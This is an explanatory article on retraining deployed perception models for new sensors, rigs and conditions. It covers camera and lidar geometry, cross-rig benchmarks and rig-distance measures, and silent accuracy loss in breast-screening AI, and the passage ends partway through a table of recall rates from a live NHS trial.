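# Fine-tuning deployed perception models for new sensors and changed conditions

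## What is a perception model, and why is it retrained after deployment?

A perception model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that turns readings from cameras, lidar, radar or medical scanners into information about the world, such as how far away a pedestrian is, which pixels show road, or which region of a brain scan is tumour. In a self-driving car, software called the planner uses this information to choose the car's path. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), a survey built around a widely used driving dataset, lists four tasks that concern individual objects: detecting road users, classifying them, tracking them and predicting their movements. Other models assign a class to every pixel or lidar point, a task called semantic segmentation.

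A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the network makes predictions on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After deployment, the weights usually stay fixed until engineers issue an update, which they do because cars get new sensors, hospitals buy new scanners and fleets move to new cities.

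### From sensor readings to a box

The two cars used to record the *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) each carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar. The lidar sweeps 32 laser beams around the car and accurately measures the positions of up to 1.4 million points a second, but it reaches only about 70 metres and leaves wide gaps between points. Each camera takes twelve pictures a second, which show colour and edges well but give little information about distance. The radars measure how fast objects are moving.

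The model should use all this to produce a 3D box around the pedestrian, along with a class name and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe the box: the three coordinates of its centre, its width, length and height, and the angle it faces.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to detect objects from lidar alone. Each lidar point has four numbers, three for its position and one for the strength of the reflection. The software divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide and treats the column above each square as a pillar. About 97 percent of the pillars are empty. For each point in the others, the software adds five numbers that give its position relative to its neighbours and to the pillar's centre. A small network then condenses each pillar into 64 learned features. The software places these features back on the grid to form an image-like view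 of the street from above, which an ordinary image network can process. This view has 64 channels, where a photograph has three. To detect a pedestrian, the detector starts from a template 0.6 metres wide, 0.8 long and 1.73 high, and predicts how far to shift, stretch and turn it.

Engineers usually divide such a detector into four parts. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) lists the number of weights in each part of its lidar detector and the properties of the data that affect it most.

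| Part | What it does | Weights | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns raw points into features | 1,360 | Distribution and intensity of the points |
| Backbone | Combines features over larger and larger areas | 4,194,304 | Viewpoint and sensor placement |
| Neck | Merges the backbone's coarse and fine features | 599,552 | Viewpoint and sensor placement |
| Head | Outputs classes and boxes | 248,527 | Object sizes and labelling rules |

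The boundaries between the parts are a matter of convention. For example, the encoder in *PillarNet* (2022), another lidar detector, includes most of the layers that would count as the backbone here.

### Where calibration comes in

A camera records an object's direction but not its distance. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) has the network estimate the distance. For every pixel, the network predicts a set of features *c* and a probability α<sub>d</sub> for each candidate distance *d*, from 4 to 45 metres in one-metre steps. The point at distance *d* receives the features α<sub>d</sub>*c*. Nearly all of a pedestrian's features therefore land in one spot when the probability is concentrated on one distance, and they spread along the line of sight when it is divided among many.

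Converting a pixel and its distance into a position relative to the car requires calibration data, stored as two matrices (tables of numbers) for each camera. The extrinsic matrix contains the camera's position and angle on the vehicle. The intrinsic matrix describes the camera's optics, mainly the focal length, which together with the image size determines the field of view.

Suppose the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the camera's axis. A camera 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels, so the pedestrian appears 1,140 × 2/20 = 114 pixels right of centre. With a 110-degree lens, the focal length is about 560 pixels and the offset shrinks to 56 pixels. If the software still used the old intrinsic matrix and assumed the same distance, it would place the pedestrian one metre to the right instead of two.

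Entering the new calibration corrects that error, but the network may still misjudge distance. Through the new lens, a person 1.73 metres tall appears 48 pixels tall instead of 99, and a network that has learned to judge distance partly by apparent size may now place the pedestrian about 40 metres away. In Philion and Fidler's design, the network estimates distance from the image alone, before the calibration matrices are applied, so only a change to the weights or the image can correct the estimate.

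Many cars combine cameras and lidar. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) projects features from both onto one grid seen from above, joins them, and uses a few more layers to smooth out small misalignments. One output head then marks the likely centres of objects, while others estimate size, rotation and velocity. The system's six cameras produce about two million feature points per frame. To save time, the software computes in advance which grid cell each point falls into. This lookup is valid only while the calibration is, so engineers have to recompute it after someone moves a camera.

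### How teams score a model

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the standard score for detectors. Suppose a test scene contains four pedestrians and the model reports five. The evaluator sorts the reports by confidence, and they turn out to be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. At each point in the list, precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians found so far. Precision is 1 when the model finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The model never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. The average precision in this simple version is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. If cars score 0.85, the mean over the two classes is 0.77, which most papers would print as 77.

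Benchmarks differ in how they decide whether a predicted box is correct. Many require it to overlap the true box by a set amount. Caesar and colleagues use the distance between the two centres on the ground, because a small error can leave no overlap for a narrow object such as a pedestrian: a box 0.6 metres wide that sits 0.7 metres too far to the side does not touch the true one. They compute average precision at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres for ten classes, so their mAP is a mean of forty numbers. A ten-point fall for pedestrians alone would lower mAP by one point.

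The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for each class as TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of pixels correctly assigned to the class, wrongly assigned to it, and missed. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 90, of which 80 are correct, then TP is 80, FP is 10 and FN is 20, so the score is 80/110, or 0.73. If the score for road is 0.95, the mean over the two classes is 0.84. Cordts and colleagues note that the measure is biased toward large objects because it adds up pixels over the whole test set, so one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh many distant ones. They therefore added a second score that gives small objects more weight.

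### Three ways to train

A team with data from a new sensor can train a model from scratch, fine-tune the deployed model, or train jointly on the old and new data. These options differ in the starting weights and in the examples used to compute the loss.

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Lang and colleagues trained PointPillars this way, with 160 passes through the training set. Fine-tuning starts with the existing model's weights and trains on the new data only. It usually uses a low learning rate, which keeps each update small so that the weights do not change much. Joint training uses old and new data together, for example by alternating between samples from each.

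*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) compares fine-tuning with joint training, and the comparison still broadly holds. Fine-tuning is fast and needs no old data, but it harms performance on the original task. Joint training does well on both the old and new tasks, but it is slow and requires large storage and access to all the original training data. The paper considers networks that must learn additional tasks, such as recognising new categories. With a new sensor, the task stays the same and only the input changes, so the conflict between old and new may be milder, but the fine-tuning loss still contains no term for the old data.

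Teams still tend to fine-tune because it saves money and time. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to label and check each image in full detail, or over 7,500 hours for their 5,000 finely labelled images. (They labelled by hand in 2016; a large offline model can now draft labels, though it also makes errors.) Recordings from several sensors cost even more because someone has to synchronise and calibrate the equipment. A new vehicle may have only a few thousand labelled frames when it first drives. Teams may also be unable to reuse the old data because, as Li and Hoiem note, it may not have been kept, may belong to someone else or may be too large.

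Fine-tuning can work with little data because much of what the old model learned still applies. For example, edges look much the same in images from the old scanner and the new one. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that features from earlier training remain useful where scans share low-level structure.

### What triggers an update

The usual occasions are these:

- A new vehicle type. Tanaka and colleagues describe a robotaxi with a main lidar on the roof and a bus with lidars at the front, the rear and the front corners, since a single roof unit on so tall and boxy a body would leave large blind spots along its lower sides. An extreme case appears in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer* (2026), where the sensors ride on a bicycle, among the cyclists and pedestrians whom car datasets show only from a car.
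- A replaced or removed sensor. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, trace differences between camera rigs to vehicle segment, packaging, cost targets and the change from one model generation to the next.
- New sensor firmware or processing software, which can alter the picture although the hardware stays put. In medical imaging, *RadEdit* (2023) counts scanner software, along with manufacturer and hardware, among the causes of altered images.
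- A new city. Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore partly because the two differ in vegetation, buildings, road markings and the side of the road on which people drive.
- New weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left heavy rain and snow out of Cityscapes, so a model trained on that dataset alone meets both for the first time in service.

These occasions involve three kinds of change, and each calls for different data. In the first, the sensor changes while the scene stays the same. *3DLabelProp* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2025) gives the example of two lidars of different construction that scanned the same scene at the same moment and produced visibly different point clouds. It also counts the mounting position as part of the sensor. In the second, the scene changes. Trucks look different in Germany and the United States, and pedestrians walk anywhere on a university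 campus but keep to the pavement in a suburb.

The third is a change in what counts as a correct label, which can lower a model's score even when it perceives the scene accurately. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a lidar dataset, labels a person standing within arm's reach of a bicycle as a "bicyclist". In *ParisLuco3D* (2023), Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that one major dataset counts bike lanes as part of the road while another counts them as part of the sidewalk, and that boxes in a third leave out large objects that pedestrians carry.

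In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) express the same distinction in symbols, where *Z* is the physical reality, *X* is the image and *Y* is the label. A new scanner changes P(*X*|*Z*), the way reality turns into an image. A new patient population changes P(*Z*). A new labelling policy changes P(*Y*|*X*), the label that a given image receives.

Terms vary between fields, and some cover more than one kind of change. *ParisLuco3D* uses "label shift" for changed labelling rules, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it for a change in the mix of classes and calls changed rules "concept shift". *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* puts both new scanners and new patients under "covariate shift", where the images change but the right answer for any given image does not. That assumption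 fails in the lens example, because a 48-pixel pedestrian is 40 metres away through the old lens and 20 metres away through the new one.

A team adapting a model to a new sensor needs recordings from that sensor. If the model is moving to a new city with the same sensor, recordings made there with that sensor may be enough. For new labelling rules, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without assumptions about how the rules differ, and they expect that people may have to relabel some of the data. These changes often happen together. They give the example of a model built on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and a different mix of ages.

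Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whatever the trigger. A team can freeze some of them. Tanaka and colleagues, for example, hold the encoder and head fixed and train only the backbone and neck, but every box the detector outputs still depends on 4.8 million weights that may have changed. The tests that cleared the deployed model, at night, in rain, and on children half hidden by parked cars, were run with the old weights. Unless the new data include such cases, the fine-tuning loss does not penalize the model for getting worse at them. The model may now do worse on some of them, and until the team decides how much to retest and does so, the old results are weak evidence about the updated model.

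## What does a new sensor setup do to a model trained on the old one?

A trained model usually loses accuracy when a team installs it, without changing its weights, on a vehicle with a new sensor configuration (the number, type, position, orientation or settings of the sensors). The amount lost is the cross-sensor gap. Part of this gap follows from simple geometry.

### A lower camera makes a car seem farther away

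On a flat road, with a level camera, the spot where a car's tyres touch the ground appears *y* pixels below the horizon:

*y* = *f* · *h* / *Z*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *h* the height of the camera and *Z* the distance to the car, so *Z* = *f* · *h* / *y*. All pictures from one vehicle type share the same *f* and *h*, so a network can learn the link between *y* and *Z* without being given *f* or *h*, but that link then holds only for that vehicle type.

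In images from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a car 20 metres away touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. If a new vehicle has the camera at 1.0 metre, the same car touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. In the old training images, 50 pixels meant 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 metres, so a model that relies on this cue alone places the car 10 metres too far away. It overestimates every distance by the same factor of 1.5. A higher camera has the opposite effect, so with the camera at 2.0 metres, the model would place the car 15 metres away.

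Some networks rely heavily on this cue. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street photographs and tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from one image. When they moved a car up the picture without shrinking it, the estimated distance grew roughly as it should. Shrinking the car while leaving its tyres in place did not change the estimate. They also cropped the pictures to imitate a camera tilted by two or three degrees, and the network's estimate of the horizon moved by only about 70 percent of the true shift. The network evidently drew some information about the camera's angle from the picture, but too little to correct fully for the tilt.

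MonoDepth is an old network, and current detectors may weigh the cues differently. Apparent size, overlap between objects, texture and converging lines all carry information about depth. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, measured the combined result in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained GUP Net, a single-camera 3D detector, at the height of a car's camera and tested it at other heights. With the camera 0.70 metres lower, GUP Net placed objects 0.53 metres too far away on average, and with the camera 0.76 metres higher, 0.63 metres too close. The directions match the formula, but the errors are much smaller than the formula alone would give. (Errors in opposite directions cancel in such an average, so the typical error is probably larger.)

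Average precision fell from 53.8 at the original camera height to 9.5 with the lower camera and 7.2 with the higher one. This score counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least 70 percent. For a car four metres long that faces the camera, a box of exactly the right size fails once it sits about 71 centimetres too far back. When the required overlap was 50 percent, the score fell from 76.5 to about 41 at both new heights. Kumar and colleagues replaced one predicted quantity at a time with its true value. Correcting the depth raised the lower camera's score from 9.5 to 34.8, more than any other single correction.

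Changing a camera's lens can do more harm than changing its height. A new height changes how far below the horizon a car's tyres appear, but not the car's apparent size, so a network that also uses size to judge distance still has one good cue. A wider lens shrinks the car and moves its tyres toward the horizon by the same factor. Both cues then make the car seem equally too far away, so neither can correct the other. If a 90-degree lens replaces a 65-degree one, a car 20 metres away appears to be 31 metres away by both cues.

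### How many beams strike a pedestrian?

A lidar measures distance directly, so a different mounting height does not cause this kind of error. But a new lidar changes how many points land on each object and how they are arranged.

A lidar with widely spaced beams returns far fewer points from the same object than one with closely spaced beams. For example, a pedestrian 1.73 metres tall and 40 metres away spans about 2.5 degrees vertically. A coarse lidar with beams 2 degrees apart hits the pedestrian with one or two of them, while a fine lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart does so with about 25. If both take a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally, each beam adds about four points on a person 0.6 metres wide, so the coarse lidar returns between four and eight points and the fine one about a hundred. In the fine lidar's recordings, a pedestrian with six points would be roughly 160 metres away,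 so a network trained on them has had little chance to learn that six points at 40 metres can be a person.

These spacings come from real products. For *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) mounted four lidars in turn on the same roadside bracket and drove the same kinds of vehicles past each. The median spacing between beams was 1.98 degrees for the 16-beam unit, 0.99 for the 32-beam unit, and 0.10 for both the 80-beam and 128-beam units. The last two put nearly the same pattern on the road because each has 77 beams below the horizon, at almost identical angles. The larger unit's 48 extra beams all point above the horizon. The beam count in a product's name is therefore a poor guide to how similar two lidars are. Cui and colleagues instead count the beams that fall within the angle an object covers. For a car 40 metres away, the 80-beam unit has 21 such beams. A unit with 80 evenly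 spaced beams over the same field of view would have seven.

Packing beams into a narrow band makes the data sensitive to mounting height. The two larger units have 50 beams in the five degrees just below the horizontal. When the lidar is 1.5 metres high, 72 beams hit a car 7.5 metres away. At 2.5 metres, the lidar looks down on the car more steeply, so the car falls outside the dense band and only seven beams hit it. With the 16-beam unit, the number falls from six to four. The extra metre made almost no difference to the number of points on distant cars. A bus operator who mounts a familiar lidar higher than before may therefore get much sparser data on nearby objects. Cui and colleagues trained a separate detector for each lidar, so they did not measure how a model trained on one lidar performs on another.

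### The same scenes through fourteen rigs

Most driving datasets use a single rig, so comparing two datasets mixes the effect of the cameras with the effects of the city, weather and labelling rules. Bader and colleagues, at Porsche, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Esslingen University, isolated the effect of the cameras by using the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded every vehicle's movements once and replayed them exactly for each of 14 rigs. The benchmark has 115 scenes, each 30 seconds long, at two frames per second. The rigs have 105 cameras in total, which gives 724,500 images.

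The base rig, R1, is an SUV with eight cameras, each with a 65-degree field of view. Five variants of R1 each change one thing about the cameras: their angles, positions, field of view (to 90 degrees), or number (to six or ten). Eight other rigs differ from R1 in several ways at once. For example, R5 is a sports car with four 120-degree cameras, R6 is a fire engine with nine cameras, and R9 is a heavy goods vehicle with cameras on its roof. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes an earlier simulated dataset, CamShift, which covered only the change from a subcompact car to an SUV. Detectors lost accuracy there too.

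Bader and colleagues tested four detectors, all with cameras alone. BEVDet and BEVFusion estimate a distance for each part of the image, in the manner of Philion and Fidler. Fast-BEV projects image features into a grid of 3D cells. PETR attaches information about 3D position to the image features and leaves it to a transformer, a network that compares all features with one another, to find the objects. The team trained each detector on one rig and tested it on the others, which produced a matrix of results with a row for each training rig and a column for each test rig. For a model trained on rig *i* and tested on rig *j*, the relative loss is

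loss(*i* → *j*) = [mAP(*i* → *i*) − mAP(*i* → *j*)] / mAP(*i* → *i*)

A detector that scores 0.16 on its own rig and 0.04 on another has lost 75 percent of its score. The formula measures this loss against the model's score on its old rig, not against the score of a model trained on the new one. If the new rig is harder for any detector, perhaps because it has fewer cameras, the transfer loss also includes the drop caused by that difficulty.

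BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely under unfamiliar fields of view. The lens example above may explain why, at least for BEVDet and BEVFusion, which estimate distance from the image alone. Fast-BEV and PETR also performed much worse on the fire engine and the goods vehicle. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better when trained on one of the more varied rigs, R6 to R9.

Mixing rigs in training helped only partly. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on data from R1 to R6, keeping the total to the size of one rig's dataset. They then compared it on three unseen rigs with models trained on those rigs. Its performance was 38 percent lower on R7, 71 percent lower on R8 and 48 percent lower on R9. On average, mixing rigs gave better results than training on a single rig, but the best single training rigs did better still.

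All four detectors scored low even on the rigs they were trained on. Average mAP there, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.163 for BEVFusion, 0.155 for BEVDet, 0.149 for PETR and 0.090 for Fast-BEV. With scores this low, a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Fast-BEV, for example, loses a third of its accuracy if its mAP drops by 0.03. The near-total collapses are too large to be explained by this effect, but moderate differences between detectors are less reliable.

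### A distance between two rigs

Testing every detector on every rig takes a lot of work, so Bader and colleagues propose two measures for predicting the loss in performance using only calibration data.

Rig Variance, or RigV, describes how much the cameras on a single rig differ from one another. For each pair of cameras it computes

*D* = λ<sub>t</sub>Δt + λ<sub>r</sub>Δr + λ<sub>f</sub>Δf

and then averages *D* over all pairs. Δt is the distance between the two cameras divided by the largest such distance on the rig, Δr is the angle between their orientations divided by π, and Δf is the difference between their fields of view divided by 180. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the three λ values are weights. Detectors tended to do worse when tested on rigs with a high RigV. The measure cannot register a change that affects all cameras equally, however. R1 has eight 65-degree lenses and its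 wide-angle variant has eight 90-degree lenses in the same places, so both have the same RigV, although a change of this kind is among the most damaging.

Rig Contrastive Distance, or RigCD, compares two rigs, *A* and *B*. For camera *i* on one and camera *j* on the other, the difference is

*C*<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> · (distance between their positions) + λ<sub>r</sub> · (angle between their orientations) + λ<sub>f</sub> · (difference in field of view)

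An algorithm pairs the cameras of the two rigs so that the total difference is as small as possible. The average over these pairs is RigCD<sub>match</sub>. A second term covers the number of cameras, *N*:

RigCD<sub>count</sub> = |*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>| / max(*N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub>)

RigCD = α · RigCD<sub>match</sub> + (1 − α) · RigCD<sub>count</sub>

The predicted relative loss is *K* · RigCD. Bader and colleagues fitted the weights, α, and *K* separately for each detector to the losses they had measured among R1 and its variants. For BEVFusion they obtained λ<sub>t</sub> = 2.178, λ<sub>r</sub> = 0.537, λ<sub>f</sub> = 0.285, α = 0.494, and *K* = 0.257.

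Replacing the eight 65-degree lenses of R1 with 90-degree ones changes only the field of view, because the positions, angles and number of cameras stay the same. Each pair of cameras then differs by 0.285 × 25 = 7.1, RigCD is 0.494 × 7.1 = 3.5, and the predicted loss is 0.257 × 3.5 = 0.90, or 90 percent. This calculation assumes that field of view is in degrees, because Bader and colleagues do not state the unit. In radians, the predicted loss would be under 2 percent, which is inconsistent with the collapse they observed. The division by 180 in RigV also suggests degrees.

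The table applies the BEVFusion values to four changes, assuming that positions are in metres, angles are in radians, and each camera keeps its partner.

| Change to R1 | RigCD | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| All lenses widened from 65 to 90 degrees | 0.494 × 0.285 × 25 = 3.52 | 90% |
| All cameras moved by 1 metre | 0.494 × 2.178 × 1 = 1.08 | 28% |
| All cameras turned by 10 degrees (0.175 radians) | 0.494 × 0.537 × 0.175 = 0.05 | 1% |
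| Two cameras added | 0.506 × 2/10 = 0.10 | 3% |

The weight λ<sub>t</sub> is per metre and λ<sub>f</sub> is per degree, so their sizes are not comparable. With the BEVFusion values, widening every lens by eight degrees counts for slightly more than moving every camera by a metre. The large λ<sub>t</sub> therefore does not by itself support Bader and colleagues' conclusion that camera position is the main cause of the gap and that field of view matters less.

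Their own ablation, which removed one term at a time, is also inconsistent with that conclusion. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses matches the observed order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Without the field-of-view term, the correlation on unseen rigs fell from 0.72 to 0.33 for BEVDet and from 0.73 to 0.33 for BEVFusion. Removing the position term hardly changed the correlation for either detector. For PETR, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.22 without the position term but was still 0.79 without the field-of-view term. The most dangerous change thus depends on the detector, and a team that uses BEVDet or BEVFusion has good reason to check the lenses first.

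With all terms included, the correlations on unseen rigs were 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion, 0.80 for PETR and 0.10 for Fast-BEV. The first three are high enough to sort candidate rigs roughly from easy to hard before anyone has recorded data with them. Fast-BEV's low correlation may be largely due to the fitting. Its three weights all came out at exactly 1.000, which suggests that the procedure never changed them from their starting values, and with those weights a 25-degree difference in field of view outweighs all the other terms. Removing the field-of-view term raised Fast-BEV's correlation to 0.68. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV reached 0.59 and the others between 0.68 and 0.74.

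RigCD does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Moving from R1 to the four 120-degree cameras of R5 changes the field of view by 55 degrees, and for BEVFusion the field-of-view term alone gives a predicted loss of 199 percent, which is impossible. Bader and colleagues themselves call absolute prediction unstable. The measure also covers only geometry, leaving out lens distortion, colour and hardware quirks, all of which change when a manufacturer switches camera suppliers.

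### Evidence from real sensors

Results from real cameras are consistent with the simulated collapse. *CoIn3D* (2026) trained BEVDepth, another detector that estimates distance from the image, on either nuScenes or the Waymo dataset and tested it on the other. The two datasets' camera rigs differ greatly, and mAP fell to nearly zero in both directions. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the test cannot show how much of the fall the rigs alone caused.

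Most comparisons between lidars use datasets that differ in more than the sensor. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each lidar point. They used nuScenes, which has one lidar, and Waymo, which combines several. Trained on nuScenes, the network reached an mIoU of 69.7 there and 45.0 on Waymo. Trained on Waymo, it reached 74.7 there and 43.4 on nuScenes. Rist and colleagues caution that location, traffic and the mix of objects also differ between datasets. Tanaka and colleagues, whose robotaxi and bus carry their lidars in different places, also warn of severe performance losses between configurations.

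In *RESOLVE*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of the lidar. They mounted a 16-beam, a 64-beam and a 128-beam unit close together at each of two opposite corners of an intersection, so that all three scanned the same traffic at the same time. People drew the boxes on the densest data, and the team used them for all three resolutions. From the specifications, the beams are about 2, 0.7 and 0.35 degrees apart, so one or two beams from the 16-beam unit would hit a pedestrian at 40 metres, compared with three or four from the 64-beam unit and seven from the 128-beam unit.

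The team trained Voxel Mamba, a lidar detector, at one resolution and tested it at another. The model trained on 128-beam data lost 4.6 percent on 64-beam data and 40 percent on 16-beam data, falling from 95.4 mAP to below 60 in the second case. A Voxel Mamba trained on the 16-beam unit scored 85.7 mAP on that unit's data. About three quarters of the 40 percent loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test data, and one quarter from the 16-beam sensor's sparser data.

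Upgrading the lidar was just as harmful. The model trained on 16 beams lost 40 percent when it received data from the denser units, although those data contain more information about every object. A team that replaces an old lidar with a better one but keeps the old weights may end up with a worse system.

The 40 percent loss can't be attributed to beam count alone, because the 16-beam sensor, made by RoboSense, also has a narrower field of view and a longer range than the 64-beam and 128-beam sensors. Those two are both made by Ouster and have the same range and vertical field of view. All the sensors were stationary at a single intersection, so the percentages may not apply to moving cars.

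Detectors that combined cameras and lidar also lost accuracy when the lidar changed, even though the cameras stayed the same. BEVFusion lost much of its accuracy, and UniTR fell to almost zero in some lidar combinations. Yet UniTR had the highest score of all ten detectors on the 16-beam unit when trained on it. Ding and colleagues attribute its near-zero scores to a design that processes both sensors' data in one network and depends on the lidar for geometry. When the pattern of lidar points changes, the network also fails to align the camera features with the points.

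Deleting beams from old recordings to imitate a lidar that a team has not yet bought can give misleading results. Ding and colleagues compared data thinned in this way with data from the real units. For pedestrians within 50 metres, average precision was 0.95 with the real 16-beam lidar and 0.67 with 128-beam data thinned to 16 beams. For bicycles between 50 and 70 metres away, the figures were 0.89 and 0.24. Thinning to 64 beams, however, gave better results than the real 64-beam unit at up to 70 metres. One reason for the differences is that the beams are arranged differently. For example, keeping every eighth beam of the 128-beam unit spreads 16 beams over 45 degrees, whereas the real 16-beam unit has them within 30 degrees. The units also differ in their optics and missing returns, which deleting points does not reproduce.

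## How can accuracy fall in service without anyone noticing?

When Ding and colleagues changed the lidar and a detector lost 40 percent of its score, they could measure the loss because people had drawn boxes around the traffic. A car in service has no such boxes to check its output against, so its detector could lose as much accuracy without triggering an error message or changing any figure the engineers monitor. This is called silent degradation. Some of the best-documented cases come from breast screening, where hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer.

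### An error looks like any other output

If a detector misses the only pedestrian in view, it returns an empty list of boxes, which is also the right output for an empty street. Checking the format of the list therefore can't reveal the miss.

Confidence scores are of limited help in detecting a fall in accuracy. A classifier usually computes a raw score *z* for each class and turns it into a probability by dividing e<sup>*z*</sup> by the sum of these terms over all classes. With two classes scoring 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.95. This calculation does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested classification and segmentation models on everyday and medical images under many kinds of changed conditions. Performance estimates based on raw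 confidence were consistently higher than the models' actual performance.

True labels would reveal a fall in accuracy, but they arrive late or never. In the UK, women in the screening programme have a mammogram every three years. Further tests soon show whether a woman who was called back has cancer, but a missed cancer may not be found until symptoms appear or she is next screened. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, therefore followed women for 39 months before counting a mammogram as normal. Fleets of cars have no equivalent follow-up, and they collect so much data every day that labelling it all is impractical, according to *LanePerf* (2025), a study of lane detection. Hospitals lose a source of labels if radiologists stop reading the images, because they can no longer audit disagreements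 between the radiologists and the AI. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this problem and suggests that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays the AI classed as normal.

Even with labels, an average can hide a different result in a small group. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the AI would have called back 6.3 percent of the 77,840 women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9 percent of the 4,692 imaged on a newer one. The combined rate is 6.6 percent, close to the older machine's rate. Some groups are even smaller, such as the 136 studies from one version of the machine software in a dataset of about 40,000 mammography studies described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*. For object detectors, mAP also combines different kinds of failure. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) criticises reporting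 mAP alone because it does not show whether a detector misses objects, misclassifies them or puts the boxes in the wrong place.

### A machine upgrade that tripled the recall rate

In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests, and it is unrelated to the recall used to score detectors. A 2023 study from Grampian, in north-east Scotland, shows how much a change of machine can affect this rate. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI product, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screenings between 2016 and 2019. At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7 percent of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0 percent. The vendor had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

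The vendor then supplied a higher threshold for the site, which exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four machines, on different dates that matched the upgrade of each machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, although Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3 to 13.2 percent with the old software and from 23.8 to 38.6 percent with the new. The human first readers' recall rate did not jump, and their accuracy did not fall. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0 percent, and it would have caught 277 of 303 cancers found at screening.

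This upgrade happened to raise Mia's scores, so anyone watching the recall rate would have noticed. If it had lowered them, fewer women would have been recalled. That could have been mistaken for a welcome drop in false alarms, and some of the missed cancers might have been found only years later.

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, cite the Grampian case as one reason for checking how much British machines differ. They asked hospital physics departments for the settings stored with routine test images, and 28 of 35 departments replied, covering 498 machines of seven models between January 2023 and February 2024. Across its machines, each model had between two and seven versions of its control software and between three and ten image-processing versions or settings, which affect contrast, sharpness and noise. One Siemens model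 had ten of these image-processing versions or settings across 43 machines.

The X-ray dose, which affects how noisy an image is, varied too. Siemens machines ran at 80 to 150 percent of the manufacturer's standard dose, and only a third used the standard dose. Of the GE machines, 116 used the standard setting and 19 used a higher one. Settings also change over time. Among 26 Hologic machines that one department had tested since 2011, between two and six software versions were in use at once.

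Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI on the images, so the audit gives no estimate of how often these differences reduce accuracy. It does suggest logging the software version and settings stored with each image, as a precaution, and checking them for changes. This takes some work because manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers without a key.

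### Live use at twelve sites

Kelly and colleagues, from Google and several NHS organisations, tested Google's mammography AI first on old images and then on new ones as they arrived. The first test covered 115,973 women from five screening services. The AI found 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. Both figures are low because they include cancers that were found up to 39 months later. The AI correctly cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer, compared with 95.2 percent for the first reader. It flagged 6.5 percent of women for recall, one percentage point more than the first reader.

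The team then connected the AI to two services with 12 screening sites in London, where it processed 9,266 cases from late 2023 to early 2024. Its results did not affect anyone's care. The team had set the AI's threshold for each service using older images, mostly from 2016, and reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks.

| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
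|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

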